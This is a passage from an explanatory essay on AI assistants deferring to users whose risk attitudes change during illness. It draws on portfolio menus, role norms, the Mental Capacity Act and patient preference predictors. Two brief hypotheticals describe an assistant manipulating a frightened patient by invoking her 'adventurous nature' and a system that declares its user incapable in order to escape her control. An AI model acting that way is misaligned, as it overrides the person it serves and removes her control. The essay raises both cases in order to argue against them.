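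They model the tool on a menu of investment portfolios published by the American broker Charles Schwab. In a hypothetical history from 1970 to 2014, \$10,000 in a conservative portfolio grew to about \$390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%. The same sum in an aggressive portfolio grew to about \$892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. A woman who becomes more cautious can move from the aggressive portfolio to the conservative one without explaining herself. The provider doesn't have to guess her reasons or assume that she has become cautious, because the menu doesn't depend on knowing her.

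A menu also offers only coarse choices, and it can't help someone too ill to read it. A proxy could notice her refusal, ask about it and adjust. But a proxy is predictable only if the user knows what she wants and the system has inferred it correctly, and a serious illness makes both less certain. The woman might sensibly use a proxy for small, frequent decisions and a menu for dividing her savings, where a mistake about her wishes would do more harm.

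Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align an AI system with the norms of its role and not directly with a user's preferences, since preferences change and there may be no neutral way to say which ones count. By those norms, a good general assistant does not claim to be certain of a person's values or carelessly carry them over from one setting to another. When the options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice and does not pretend to know which is best. It also lets the person's values change without manipulating or restricting them.

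Role norms help when the assistant does not know whether the woman's gamma is 1 or 2. Whichever it is, the assistant acts well if it explains the toss, reports the uncertainty and leaves the choice to her. Role norms also explain why different systems should respond differently to the same refusal. A payment app should just cancel the order, whereas a financial adviser should ask whether the rest of her portfolio still suits her.

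The norms can conflict, however. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, which is sound advice for someone who acts in anger and regrets it. But an assistant could misuse this principle to tell a frightened patient that refusing a gamble betrays her adventurous nature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to settle what an assistant's role requires. When a patient's attitude to risk has changed, part of the answer could be that the assistant may mention an apparent conflict with her values but may not resolve it for her.

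### Where deference ends

Deference makes sense only while a person can make the decision. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test for this in England and Wales. It presumes that everyone aged 16 or over has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice.

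The Act addresses both failures described earlier. Under it, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise, and age, appearance or a medical condition cannot by itself establish that someone lacks capacity. So neither a large gamma nor a negative one is evidence of incapacity.

The test applies to one decision at one time. To decide about the toss, the woman has to understand that she would end up with 150 or 70, keep this in mind while she thinks, weigh it against what she needs, and give an answer. She can pass for the toss but fail for a complicated annuity, or fail today because of delirium and pass next week. Fear does not make her incapable, but a disturbance so severe that she could not weigh the possible win at all might.

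The patient who wants the riskier therapy has to understand that he has an even chance of living only 12 months. If he believes that the therapy cannot fail, the doctor should explain it again in a way he can follow, since the Act requires all practicable help before anyone concludes that a person cannot decide. If he understands the odds and still wants it, the doctor's preference for the safer therapy is not evidence that the patient lacks capacity. Capacity lets him choose among the treatments on offer or refuse them, but it does not oblige doctors to provide one they consider clinically inappropriate.

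In *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015), a woman refused dialysis that would probably have saved her life. Her reasons concerned the kind of life she valued, and many people would have found them hard to accept. The court held that she had capacity and could refuse.

Under the Act's code of practice, an out-of-character decision may call for further investigation but does not by itself show a lack of capacity. An assistant can reasonably apply the same standard and ask the woman about a sudden refusal that does not fit her record. If her answers suggest that she cannot understand the offer, the assistant should stop acting on the new instruction where it safely can and bring in someone qualified to assess her. It should not make the assessment itself, because a system that could declare its user incapable could escape her control whenever the two disagreed.

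### When the person cannot be asked

Once a patient has lost capacity, the Act requires the decision-maker to act in the patient's best interests. The decision-maker must consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, consult those close to the patient where practicable, and consider whether the patient is likely to regain capacity. A valid and applicable advance decision to refuse treatment takes precedence. A prediction of what the patient would have wanted can inform this process but has no authority of its own.

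Relatives are not very good at predicting which treatments a patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), a review of 16 studies, found that relatives and other surrogates were right 68% of the time. Bioethicists have therefore proposed patient preference predictors, which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people.

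*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, proposes a version for individuals, using a language model trained on material such as a person's own writing, medical records and earlier treatment decisions. This would answer part of the objection to group statistics. A predictor that recommends the safer therapy because most men of 80 choose it makes the same assumption about the patient as the assistant in the table. One trained on his own words might learn that he has always taken chances.

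But it would learn mainly from what he wrote before he fell ill. If his attitude changed afterwards, more of his old emails would make the model more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose a predictor matches people's earlier wishes 90% of the time in a choice between two treatments, and 30% of them have since switched. If its errors are unrelated to who switched, it will match their present wishes only

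0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

of the time, slightly less often than the surrogates in the review. The switching rate is invented, but studies of seriously ill patients suggest that changes of this kind are common, even if inconsistent answers account for some of them.

Testing has the same weakness, because researchers cannot ask the patients for whom doctors would use the system. They can instead compare its predictions with the answers of people who still have capacity and are imagining that they have lost it. The 2024 proposal argues that a personal predictor is feasible and desirable, but that does not show that one works in clinical practice.

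Patients also care about who decides, as well as accuracy. Some would rather have a daughter decide, even if she gets it wrong and a program would not. Others would be glad to spare her the burden. This preference should be recorded while the patient can still express it.

If hospitals do use such a predictor, it should report the date of its evidence, give more weight to what the patient said after the diagnosis, and flag when there are too few of these later statements to judge. For the man offered two therapies, the financial risks he took at 60 should carry very little weight, since attitudes to money and to survival often differ. His remark last month that he wants to reach the wedding is far better evidence.

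### A procedure, and what it costs

While the person can answer, consulting her is better than predicting her attitude. The assistant can ask her, show her what it has inferred, explain what would follow, let her correct any mistakes, and keep to reversible actions in the meantime.

| Step | In the woman's case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Does she want to take less risk with her savings, or did she refuse for another reason? | Her time and attention when she is unwell |
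| Show the inferred change | She would once risk losing 30 for an even chance of winning 43, and may now want at least 75 | It may suggest a caution she did not feel |
| State the consequences | Half her savings would move out of shares | The forecasts may be wrong |
| Let her correct it | She says that she was waiting for a hospital bill | She may misjudge herself |
| Act reversibly | The assistant makes no commitment that is expensive to undo | Some opportunities will lapse |

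The consequences matter because she can judge them. With the figures used above for shares in an ordinary year, she would keep all of her 100 in shares under Merton's formula if her gamma is 1, and half if it is 2. The assistant can tell her that moving half out of shares would cost her about 2 a year on average, but that if shares fell by 30% she would lose 15 instead of 30. If she thinks this is too cautious, she has corrected the estimate without having to understand it.

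How the assistant asks matters. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad outcome, an assistant could tell the user how likely that outcome had been and ask whether they still want it to make that kind of decision. This separates dislike of the risk from disappointment with the result. They also warn developers not to avoid liability by requiring users to approve a plan at the last second. A person endorses a plan only if they have the information, time and attention to consider it. A notice with a "Confirm" button that appears on the woman's phone as she goes into surgery gives her none of these.

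If she corrects the assistant, it should accept the correction even when its own estimate differs. It can point out the discrepancy once, but it doesn't need to prove her wrong about herself. Suppose she says that she is as bold as ever and then refuses three more tosses. The assistant should keep showing her such offers, because she says she wants them, and respect each refusal.

Acting reversibly is difficult because doing nothing can also be a risk. The toss may be available only today, and savings left in shares may fall before she replies. She can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on a temporary position, such as keeping two-thirds of her savings in shares. With the same figures for shares, this would cost her the equivalent of about 0.2% of her savings a year if her gamma is still 1, and 0.1% if it is now 2. Keeping everything in shares would cost her 1.0% a year if her gamma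 is now 2. The temporary position is worth holding for a few weeks, provided that taxes and dealing charges do not cancel the benefit. Without such an agreement, the assistant should leave her holdings as they are and take on no new risk.

For treatment there may be no middle position. The patient cannot take part of the riskier therapy, and waiting may rule out both treatments. The most useful reversible step may be to find out how long he can safely delay, then use that time to explain the options and bring in his doctor and anyone else he wants to consult.

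Repeated questions are a heavy burden for someone who is already answering doctors, insurers and relatives. Each one may remind her of her prognosis, and a long series can feel like a test of whether she is still competent. The burden falls mostly on people whose health changes most often. A message about her "changed attitude since March" could also reveal her illness to whoever picks up her phone.

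The assistant should therefore ask only when the answer could change what it does. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that her gamma has risen to 2, and otherwise it is still 1. If the assistant decided about the toss without asking, even the better of its two choices would leave her about 1.5 worse off on average than if it had asked, so asking is probably worthwhile. If the toss were a tenth of the size, she would accept it at either value, so asking would not help her.

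The assistant can also save its questions for a single conversation, held when she chooses, and let her name someone to answer the routine ones. If she tells it to stop asking, she is also deciding how to spend her time. The assistant should then follow the last attitude she stated, make no large or irreversible change based on its own inferences, and leave her an easy way to reopen the subject.
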